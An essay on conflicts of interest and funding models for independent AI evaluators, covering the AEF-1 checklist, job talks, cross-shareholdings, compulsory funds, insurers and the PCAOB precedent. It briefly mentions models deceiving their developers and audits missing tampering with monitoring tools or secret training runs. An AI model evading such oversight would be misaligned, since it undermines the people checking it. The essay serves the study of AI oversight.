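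All these rules rely on people to report their own ties. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center after The New York Times and ProPublica found that he had failed to disclose industry payments in dozens of articles. The reporters could check his declarations against the Open Payments database. No comparable register covers what AI developers pay evaluators, so false declarations and accidental omissions are harder to catch.

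### What evaluation reports have left out

Until recently, most reports on frontier models said nothing about the evaluators' conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described nine aspects of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a thorough account. Twelve reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. How evaluators were chosen, their conflicts and their contracts were scored together as one aspect, which averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine. Only three reports gave any details on it, and those were mostly about people hired to do the same tasks as the model for comparison.

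Developers wrote 13 of the 20 reports, and readers hardly need a disclosure to know that OpenAI has an interest in how its own model is reported on. Disclosure would be more useful in the other seven, which came from METR, Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes, but all seven scored zero in this category.

The scores measure what a report mentions, so an evaluator with no conflicts would also get zero if the report didn't say so. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed such omissions to a lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough to show the quality of the work. Evaluators had also received little guidance, since only eight of the 21 laws, standards and company policies in the study asked for this kind of information.

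Evaluators may not want their work history published, but Staufer and colleagues suggest that a report could describe a team's background anonymously and in aggregate. It could state, for example, that two of the nine evaluators had worked for the developer in the previous three years. That would tell readers most of what they need, although outsiders could not check it.

### The evaluators' own standard

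In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The forum has twelve member organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs it. The standard deals with conflicts of interest in four main ways:

- **Control.** Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the system under test has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
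- **Equity.** Section 2.4(3) requires disclosure of equity ties, including a stake that one of the developer's competitors holds in the evaluator.
- **Employment.** Section 2.4(5) asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- **Disclosure.** Section 2.4 also has a general requirement to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

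This was an improvement on reports that disclosed nothing. But the control clause omits competitors, and the employment question covers only current jobs, so a person who left the developer last month or starts there next month can truthfully answer no.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1's checklist with an invented family. A co-founder who runs a company with his sister gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the new organisation. While the brother is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report and accepts. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

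The best defence of AEF-1 is that its general requirement, read literally, covers the sister, the father and the job offer, and an honest evaluator would declare all three. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it. If Moore and colleagues are right that professionals mostly don't notice the pressures on them, an evaluator who feels unbiased may not think of a job interview as a potential conflict at all. Specific questions make conflicts harder to forget, and an evaluator would have to lie to hide one.

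The AI Evaluator Forum later went further than AEF-1 on control. Its open letter of September 2026 called for embedded evaluators not to be owned or governed by "frontier AI companies", a term that includes the developer's rivals. AEF-1's control clause could adopt the same wording.

### Job talks with the company under assessment

The most serious real case Bak-Coleman gives comes from METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was correct because job talks are not employment.

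Bak-Coleman cites METR's own report for the talks, so METR disclosed them even though the checklist did not cover them. It is unclear how much they mattered. Bak-Coleman doesn't say when the talks began or what the evaluator worked on, and there is no evidence that the talks changed a finding. But the team was small enough that one person could have had a lot of influence, and readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

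METR's own conflict policy is stricter than the checklist. Staff are asked to write down the full details of a conflict and how the person contributed, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, part 1). Many reasonable people would probably trust an assessment less if one of its authors hoped to be hired by the company being assessed.

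Under the American accounting profession's code of conduct, an auditor who seeks a job with a client, or receives an offer from one, must promptly tell the audit firm and stop working on that client's audit until the matter is settled. An AI evaluator could do the same with little disruption, since the rest of the team can carry on. But the rule wouldn't cover an evaluator who privately hopes for an offer later.

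A strict version of the accountants' rule would also let a developer remove an evaluator it found too persistent by offering that person a job. The rule should therefore also forbid the developer to recruit anyone on the evaluation team until some time after the report is published.

### How long should a cooling-off period be?

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a developer. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so they address the gap in AEF-1's employment question more directly than AEF-1 does. The effect of a cooling-off period depends on its length and on whether it applies to people leaving the developer, joining it, or both.

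Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and expects to earn $800,000 a year at a developer. Over the next five years, the move is worth an extra $3 million, or $2.4 million if the evaluator has to wait a year first. The wait removes only a fifth of the gain, and someone who would slant a report for $3 million might well do it for $2.4 million.

In practice the wait probably deters more than that. After a year, the developer may have stopped hiring, or the manager who liked the report may have left. A developer also can't easily promise a job in advance without leaving a record. A longer wait would be more effective but would make evaluators harder to recruit.

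### Former employees and consultants

Two of Bak-Coleman's other cases concern people who had worked with OpenAI before they evaluated its models. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on how AI might persuade people, and OpenAI lists Hewitt as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated how GPT-4o and other models behave in conversations about mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Cunningham's notes on the move date from September 2025, about eight months before the report came out. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI.

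The work histories are public, and medical journals would normally expect authors to declare ties like these. But the ties don't show that either report was biased in OpenAI's favor. Hewitt's consulting was about persuasion, a different subject from the Transluce report. WIRED reported in 2025 that Cunningham left OpenAI over concerns that its economic research was turning into advocacy, which if anything suggests a bias against the company.

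The omissions still matter because the AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to both projects as early uses of AEF-1. If readers can't learn about a recent job even from these examples, the form needs another question, such as "Has anyone on the team worked for or advised the developer or its competitors in the past 36 months?"

A declaration would be enough for most former employees, because their pay no longer depends on the developer. The exception is anyone who still owns shares in the developer, since they gain if it does well.

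### A rival's investment in the evaluator

Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Goodfire is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot. If Anthropic still holds its stake, OpenAI has let a company partly owned by a rival examine the inside of its models.

AEF-1's control clause would allow this, because it only restricts control by the developer under test. The equity clause would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if it ran an evaluation under AEF-1. A small stake usually brings little control, and Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements establish the investment and the agreement with OpenAI, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

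The direction of any bias is also unclear. Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder that competes with OpenAI, might like to see OpenAI embarrassed. But OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, as Mowshowitz noted, which gives Goodfire a reason to please it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, so leniency would harm the public less here than in a published verdict. OpenAI can also protect its own interests, and it could have learned of Anthropic's investment from Goodfire's own announcement.

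The heart associations' rule would clearly count Anthropic's stake as relevant, but their remedy, recusal, doesn't work as well here. A panel of 15 cardiologists can vote without one member, but if the conflict belongs to the evaluator as an organisation, all its staff share it and nobody is left to vote. The remaining options are to disclose the stake, sell it or find another evaluator. OpenAI could also ask an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic to repeat the most important part of the work.

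### Relatives and colleagues

Conflict-of-interest rules can cover only some relatives. A spouse's shares usually benefit a person as much as their own would, because couples share money. A sister's shares normally don't, but people care about their sisters. Bak-Coleman's invented founder gives his shares to his sister so that he no longer owns them on paper. Bak-Coleman offers no real example of a relative's shares affecting an AI evaluation, so this gap is hypothetical for now.

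A disclosure rule should cover all shares held by the evaluator's household. Outside the household, it should cover only interests that the evaluator knows about and that are large enough to matter to the relative who holds them, because asking every evaluator for the finances of all their cousins would be intrusive and produce a lot of useless information. The rule should also treat shares given away in the past few years as if the giver still owned them.

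Ties between friends and colleagues are even harder for these rules to cover. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. These ties would matter if Transluce had to review METR's work, or if a funder asked one organisation whether the other deserved a grant, though they don't bias either organisation towards a developer. In a field this small, many capable reviewers will have similar ties.

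### Donors with shares in AI companies

In the first of two posts, Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three kinds of organization. Bak-Coleman argues that a non-profit between the investor and the evaluator doesn't necessarily remove the investor's influence, and complains in the second post that AEF-1 lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

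Some of these links are easy to verify. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given grants to Apollo Research. Bak-Coleman drew a larger network of such ties with extensive help from AI and invites readers to report errors.

A link doesn't show that money changed a finding, and the financial incentive here looks fairly weak. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $500 million in a developer's shares. An evaluation that cut the share price by 5% would cost the foundation $25 million, or 0.25% of its assets. A foundation that funds evaluators because it fears dangerous AI would probably accept that loss. A donor who moves the shares into a charity no longer profits personally, a reply that Bak-Coleman expects, but the charity would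 still have more to give away if the developer did well.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil investors funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which then funded the organisations that inspect oil companies. Few people would trust those inspectors, so the comparison captures how such funding looks, but it captures the incentives less well. Oil companies generally want weaker rules, while many donors to AI safety also pay for campaigns for stronger ones. People who have moved between these organisations also don't always favour their old employers. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs the evaluation group Guidelight. In 2025 Hedley helped organise an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure.

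Donors probably have more influence over which risks evaluators study than over what they find. If most of the money comes from people worried about AI causing a catastrophe, there will be many tests of whether models deceive their developers and fewer of whether they reject job applicants unfairly. No conflict form would reveal this imbalance, because each report could be sound.

Bak-Coleman is as concerned about public trust as about bias, and disclosure could help with trust. An evaluator could name every donor that provides more than, say, 5% of its budget, and list that donor's known holdings in AI companies. After the first post, people involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 as their answer on independence. AEF-1 deals reasonably with fees and control, but it doesn't cover donors' investments.

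### What happens when people disclose

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure is an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Volunteers estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high.

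Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about it discounted the advice by about $2.70 more than those who didn't, but the advice they received was about $4 higher, and they earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the volunteers to discount their advice, and raised the figure to compensate. Or they may have felt that warning the volunteers entitled them to put their own interests first.

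The experiment suggests that disclosure can do harm, but its setting was unusual. The advisers were strangers to the volunteers, had no professional standards to uphold and couldn't be punished. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure could reduce bias when the people receiving advice could penalise the adviser. The advisers in the coin experiment also couldn't avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down so that they could declare they had none.

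This second result is more encouraging for AI evaluation. Evaluators who must publicly report job interviews and shareholdings have more reason to postpone the interviews or sell the shares. But they can't as easily stop depending on developers for access, so disclosure won't help much with that conflict.

Readers have trouble using disclosures even when advisers behave well. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a journal of emergency medicine with 838 peer reviewers, experts whose task was to look for weaknesses in 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and others didn't. The two groups gave almost identical average ratings, 2.74 and 2.70 out of 5.

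Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious of sound work. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's rigor and declared funding. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. If a disclosure makes readers distrust good and bad work equally, it is unfair to careful evaluators and gives them less reason to be careful.

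Part of the difficulty is that readers can't tell from a declaration how large the bias is. In the market described earlier, an honest evaluator passes one in five defective sepsis alarms by mistake, so about one in 21 approved alarms is defective. If job talks with the maker lead the evaluator to pass two in five defective alarms, one in 11 approved alarms is defective, and if three in five, about one in eight. A hospital that learns only about the talks can't tell which of these figures applies.

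### When somebody should stand aside

Disclosure is most useful when people can compare many declarations. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that trials with shareholding authors favoured the treatment more often, which they could show only because those authors had declared their shares. If AI evaluators reported jobs, shares and donors in the same format for several years, researchers could start to measure which ties are associated with lenient verdicts. Readers, who now mostly have to guess, would then have some basis for deciding how much to trust a verdict from an evaluator with such ties.

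Recusal makes more sense than disclosure when one person could gain a lot from a particular verdict and somebody else can take over. Job talks with the developer and directly held shares meet both conditions. An evaluator shouldn't rely on disclosure for these, because they are easy to identify and readers can't correct for them. With old jobs, distant relatives and donors' investments, the gain is smaller or less certain, so disclosure will usually be enough.

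Evaluators could also limit what a person with a tie may do, as the heart associations do. A former OpenAI engineer could suggest where to look for problems, while colleagues without the tie decide what counts as a failure and write the conclusions. The report should state who did what, since a tie matters much more for the person who chose the failure threshold than for the person who fixed the software.

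Somebody also has to decide which ties are serious. Under AEF-1, evaluators report their own conflicts. In the OpenAI pilot, Transluce agreed that OpenAI could screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has good reason to look for ties to Anthropic or Google, which might put its secrets at risk. It has much less reason to object to an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares or wants to work there, but those are the ties the public most needs caught.

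## Who else could choose and pay the evaluator?

An evaluator that discloses every conflict of interest still has a reason to please the developer that hired it. A government laboratory, an insurer or a fund that developers must pay into could hire the evaluator instead. Any of these would weaken the developer's influence over the evaluator, but each could face pressures of its own.

### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

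Kalkar and colleagues have published the most detailed design. It splits the work between several bodies so that companies pay for evaluations without controlling them.

Suppose the law requires an independent evaluation of the sepsis alarm. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that decision to lawmakers so that evaluators don't decide which products need evaluating. A designation body would already have decided which laboratories may test hospital AI. Each of these laboratories would be an independent verification organization (IVO), but only for a defined kind of work, so a laboratory qualified to test AI tutors couldn't automatically test sepsis alarms. The designation body wouldn't evaluate products itself, but it would check a sample of the laboratories' work and could suspend or remove those that did it badly.

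The alarm's maker would pay a compulsory fee in advance to a fund administrator housed in the designation body but governed separately. Laboratories would then bid by submitting test plans. An allocation committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would assign the work by rotation or competition. The maker could object to a laboratory that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

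If the maker refused to hand over the records of patients the alarm had missed, it could offer an alternative, such as a sample. An arbitration authority would settle the dispute with a binding decision. A laboratory that still lacked what it needed could report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so the maker couldn't pass by withholding damaging records.

The administrator would pay the laboratory as it reached agreed milestones, without seeing the findings. The laboratory would earn nothing extra for a favourable report or for a long list of faults. If the maker disputed the result, other evaluators could review it or repeat the test. A protected reserve would fund this work, and neither the maker nor the first laboratory could veto it.

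The maker would be unable to punish a strict laboratory by withholding future contracts. The Gujarat experiment supports this part of the design, since auditors reported more honestly once researchers assigned, paid and checked them. But the laboratory would depend on the administrator for its next job, and an administrator who wanted quick, uncontroversial evaluations could pressure it to provide them.

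Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in the proposal. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them organise a project that develops shared testing methods, which the fund would also support. They want independent evaluation to cover AI in schools, hiring and other everyday uses as well as frontier models, which would create a lot more work for evaluators.

### Banning evaluators from selling advice

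A laboratory that finds a fault in the sepsis alarm could offer to fix it for a fee. It would have a reason to find faults it knows how to repair, and later to certify that its own repair had worked. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling remedial or advisory services to the companies they evaluate. The laboratory could still describe the fault in its report and state what evidence would show that the maker had fixed it.

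This ban is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The law bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial system design and several other services to the companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

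The evidence that consulting fees corrupt audits is weaker than the Enron scandal suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned from other services and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. The audit fee alone may put so much pressure on auditors to please clients that consulting fees add little, or the fear of lawsuits may have deterred most auditors from withholding warnings.

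A ban on advice also has a drawback when experts are scarce, because someone who understands sepsis alarms would have to choose between testing a company's product and helping to improve it. The ban also wouldn't clearly cover Accenture's conflict of interest, which comes mainly from helping other companies use Claude, not from advising Anthropic. To do so, a rule would have to include joint business with the developer as well as services sold to it.

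### How similar bodies have fared

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from five existing arrangements. The best known is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to oversee auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, or "skilled person". The Health Effects Institute funds research on air pollution. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. The International Accord inspects garment factories.

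| Model | Who pays | Who selects | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers, through a compulsory fee | Companies choose their auditors; the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the budget and fee; Congress |
| Skilled-person review | The firm under review | The FCA, or the firm with the FCA's approval | The FCA, by not ordering a review |
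| Health Effects Institute | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | Independent committees, one for choosing research and another for reviewing it | Either sponsor, by withdrawing |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The board chooses its cases and proposes new members | Meta, by not topping up the trust |
| International Accord | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | The accord's own inspectors choose what to inspect | Brands, by not signing or renewing |

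Only some of these arrangements stop a company from choosing who evaluates it. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, American companies still choose and pay their own auditors, although independent directors now make the choice instead of executives. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects some of the audits afterwards.

Those inspections seem to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors of US-listed companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. But auditors can game inspections. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to tidy up their files. The leaks came from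 a PCAOB employee who had moved to KPMG and another who hoped to work there.

A skilled person can reach a conclusion that the paying firm dislikes. In 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how the bank RBS had treated struggling small businesses, and the reviewers concluded in 2016 that inappropriate treatment was widespread. The FCA published only summaries, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

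The Health Effects Institute's best-known success came in 2000, when a new team it had commissioned largely confirmed the findings of two studies linking fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, so the team reanalysed the data. This is encouraging for AI because vehicle makers had helped pay for the reanalysis, even though its result supported tighter rules on pollution.

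Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's decisions in 14 of the 20 cases it decided in 2021. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its wider recommendations. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content, and the board later complained that the company had acted hastily. Secure funding let the board criticise Meta, but the board had no power to stop the change.

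The garment accord began in Bangladesh in 2013, after the collapse of the Rana Plaza building killed more than 1,100 people. Its engineers inspected over 1,600 factories, and by 2021 the factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Brands joined voluntarily, but those that signed took on legally binding duties. In 2020, after pressure from the government and factory owners, the accord handed its work in Bangladesh to a new council, where factory owners hold a third of the board seats.

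### Four rival designs

Brundage and colleagues favour accredited private auditors over a central fund. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would set standards and could remove an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would also state the assurance level of every audit, so that readers know how much the auditor could check. The forecasts in the table date from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

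| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
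| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. METR's assessment of Anthropic had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews and access to internal data. But a level 2 audit would normally also check records of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic dropped that check.

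Audit levels describe depth, but Brundage and colleagues would also require funding from someone other than the developer at level 3. They don't choose a payment model for lower levels because there is little evidence about which works best, though they wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from wider auditing.

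Developers could also pool their money voluntarily. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the evaluators and rotate them between companies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, to start the fund.

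Governments already test some models themselves, and a government tester doesn't need the developer's money. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

Finally, an insurer could choose the evaluator. An insurer that accepts a lenient report on a sepsis alarm may have to pay the patients' claims, so it has a good reason to want an accurate one. An early example of this idea is the association that a group of businessmen founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Brundage and colleagues find the idea promising, and some of them are from the AI Underwriting Company, which offers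 insurance for AI.

But an insurer only worries about the losses it covers. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, the policy pays at most $50 million, and a thorough evaluation would cost $300,000 and halve the risk. The evaluation would save society $5 million on average but the insurer only $25,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it. Insurers are therefore better suited to choosing evaluators for hospital software than for catastrophic risks from frontier models. Even for hospital software, nobody will need the insurance unless the law makes somebody liable for the harm.

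### Can developers still shop around?

The compulsory fund does the most to prevent a developer from hiring a lenient evaluator, but a company might still get one by choosing how to categorize its product. If different laboratories are qualified for "sepsis prediction" and "patient monitoring", the maker could put its alarm in whichever category has the more lenient testers. The designation body would have to watch for this, perhaps by comparing pass rates across categories.

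Accreditation alone would only remove the worst auditors from the developer's choices. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, which make it harder for the developer to reward an auditor with a comfortable scope or deadline. But the developer could still choose the most lenient accredited auditor.

A fund supported by voluntary contributions from developers would choose the evaluator, but a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing. If five members each paid $10 million, losing one would reduce the fund's income by a fifth. That risk could influence the fund's managers when they assign the next evaluation.

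A developer can't choose between government laboratories within one country, though it could launch first in a country with weaker testing. It can choose between insurers. A lenient insurer would eventually pay more in claims, but that could take several years, and the system could be used on many patients in the meantime.

### Withheld evidence and trade secrets

"Insufficient evidence" is a useful finding only if it has consequences. Suppose the maker's records show that its alarm misses a third of sepsis cases. The maker would rather have a report of "insufficient evidence" than one that describes the missed patients, especially if hospitals can buy the product either way. Kalkar and colleagues leave it to regulators, courts and buyers to decide what a finding means. A regulator should therefore withhold approval when evidence is missing, unless the maker has a good reason for not supplying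 it. Brundage and colleagues similarly would have auditors draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals to supply evidence.

The other designs have less power to demand evidence. A voluntary fund can pay an evaluator but can't make a developer open its files. Government testers also depend on the developer's goodwill when access is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum says its members bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to judge when assessors come in and how deeply they test. An insurer has more leverage, because it can refuse to cover a company that won't answer its questions, and a company that lies on its application may lose its cover.

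Developers object that giving evaluators deeper access makes theft and leaks more likely. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, identify seven kinds of risk, including stolen models, compromised passwords and evaluators who keep their access after the work ends. A central fund could increase the risk of leaks, because an evaluator it assigned to several rival developers in turn would learn secrets from all of them.

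Part of the answer is to control access instead of refusing it. Kalkar and colleagues would have the designation body check evaluators' security and let evaluators see sensitive material only where they can't copy it. Evaluators could also assign separate teams to rival companies. Some of the technical tools are still immature, though. Brundage and colleagues describe a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but Anthropic and the British institute had tried it only on small models not in commercial use.

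The need for confidentiality is a stronger reason against publishing everything than against showing it to an evaluator. Under the compulsory fund, the developer and the designation body would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits. A regulator could then act on the evidence without the developer's rivals seeing it.

### Too few people, too little time

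None of these designs would quickly produce more evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised organisations testing frontier models employed only a few hundred full-time staff combined. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 people in total.

For frontier models, a shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than money. If five companies each gave $10 million to the voluntary fund, it could pay for about 50 audits at level 2, assuming they cost $1 million each, but it would struggle to find 50 qualified teams.

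The shortage would be worse if the rules covered ordinary uses of AI, as Kalkar and colleagues want. If three people needed two months to evaluate each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA has cleared, the work would take almost 700 person-years. Hospitals and universities could supply some of these people, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers. A new system would still have to start with the riskiest products, or it would encourage the kind of cheap, superficial audits that Gujarat had.

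Assigning evaluators also works less well when few are qualified. If only two laboratories can test sepsis alarms and one of them also sells an alarm, the maker knows the other will be assigned. The designation body would hesitate to remove the only qualified laboratory, even if its work were poor. Kalkar and colleagues would let several organisations combine their skills for one evaluation, and would spend part of the fund on training and support for new entrants.

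Delay is a related objection. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases. Suppose bidding takes three weeks, a dispute over access takes two, the tests take six and the developer's response takes three. The report would arrive after 14 weeks, when a newer model was probably already on sale. Government testers also have difficulty keeping up with releases. Five developers releasing a model every two months would produce 30 models a year, twice as many as the British institute tested per year on average from 2023 to 2025.

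Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by auditing the company as a whole. Once or twice a year, an auditor would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company decides to release a model. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger extra checks, and software would monitor the fastest changes. This seems workable for frontier developers, though the auditor would need permanent access. This approach matters less for a sepsis alarm, because a hospital can usually wait 14 weeks.

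An audit's financial burden depends heavily on the developer's size. For a company that spends $19 billion a year on AI, a $1 million audit adds about 0.005%. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue, even a $300,000 audit would take 6% of it. The sliding scale that Kalkar and colleagues propose would help small companies, but only by charging large ones more than their own evaluations cost. Large companies will call that a tax. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has already said that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The best reply is that patients and the public are otherwise harmed by weak testing they never agreed to.

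### Who could capture the new body?

The PCAOB has the features that reformers recommend for an AI equivalent. It is a non-profit outside the civil service, it can pay more than the government does, and companies have to fund it. These features kept companies from refusing to pay, but they did not protect the PCAOB from politicians.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the compulsory fee for 2026 by 18.4%, to $306 million, CFO Dive reported. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 47 years at EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects.

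In August 2026 the PCAOB reported that Big Four auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 8% of the audits it inspected, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%.

The improvement could be real. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The rates had already been falling, and two smaller firms also improved, though inspectors still faulted about a third of their audits. The PCAOB chooses audits largely by risk, so a change in which audits it picked could also have affected the figures.

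CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is more suspicious of the improvement. It calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% or 17%, and notes that the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. The Big Four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas in 2025 they all had the same date. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, but says this is speculation. There is no public evidence that Logothetis or anyone else intervened for EY.

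Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An AI evaluation body should therefore publish how many findings it changed after a company objected, even if it can't publish the findings themselves. The public could then look into any sudden jump in that number.

The episode also shows a weakness in the compulsory fund's design. Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget and fees, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. They suggest it may be wise to protect the designation body from political shifts and funding restrictions, but whoever approves the fund's budget could still underfund it. Government laboratories are even more vulnerable to political pressure, because ministers control their staff and mission as well as their money. Politicians have less control over insurers and private auditors,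 but industry can influence them more easily.

Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members and draw the money from several sources. If three governments each appointed a third of the board, no single government could replace a majority. A fund could also collect fees several years ahead and put them in an irrevocable trust, like the one Meta set up for its Oversight Board. A hostile government would then need time and new legislation to stop the work.

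Too much protection could let evaluators capture the body. They gain from every new evaluation the law requires, and many of the experts who would advise the body work for evaluation organisations. Brundage and colleagues would give a significant share of the board's seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. Hospitals, patients and insurers would be sensible choices, since lenient evaluations harm them and unnecessary ones raise the prices they pay.

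## How do laws define an independent evaluator?

Most American laws and bills on AI evaluators let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, but forbid some ties between the two, such as shareholdings and fees that depend on the result. None of the main ones creates a compulsory fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. The laws and bills differ considerably on whether evaluation is required and on who decides which evaluators qualify.

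The state and federal texts that make evaluation compulsory cover only frontier models, so the maker of a sepsis alarm could ignore them.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois legislature passed the law, SB 315, in May 2026, and the governor signed it in July. From 1 January 2028, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether its internal controls work, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe.

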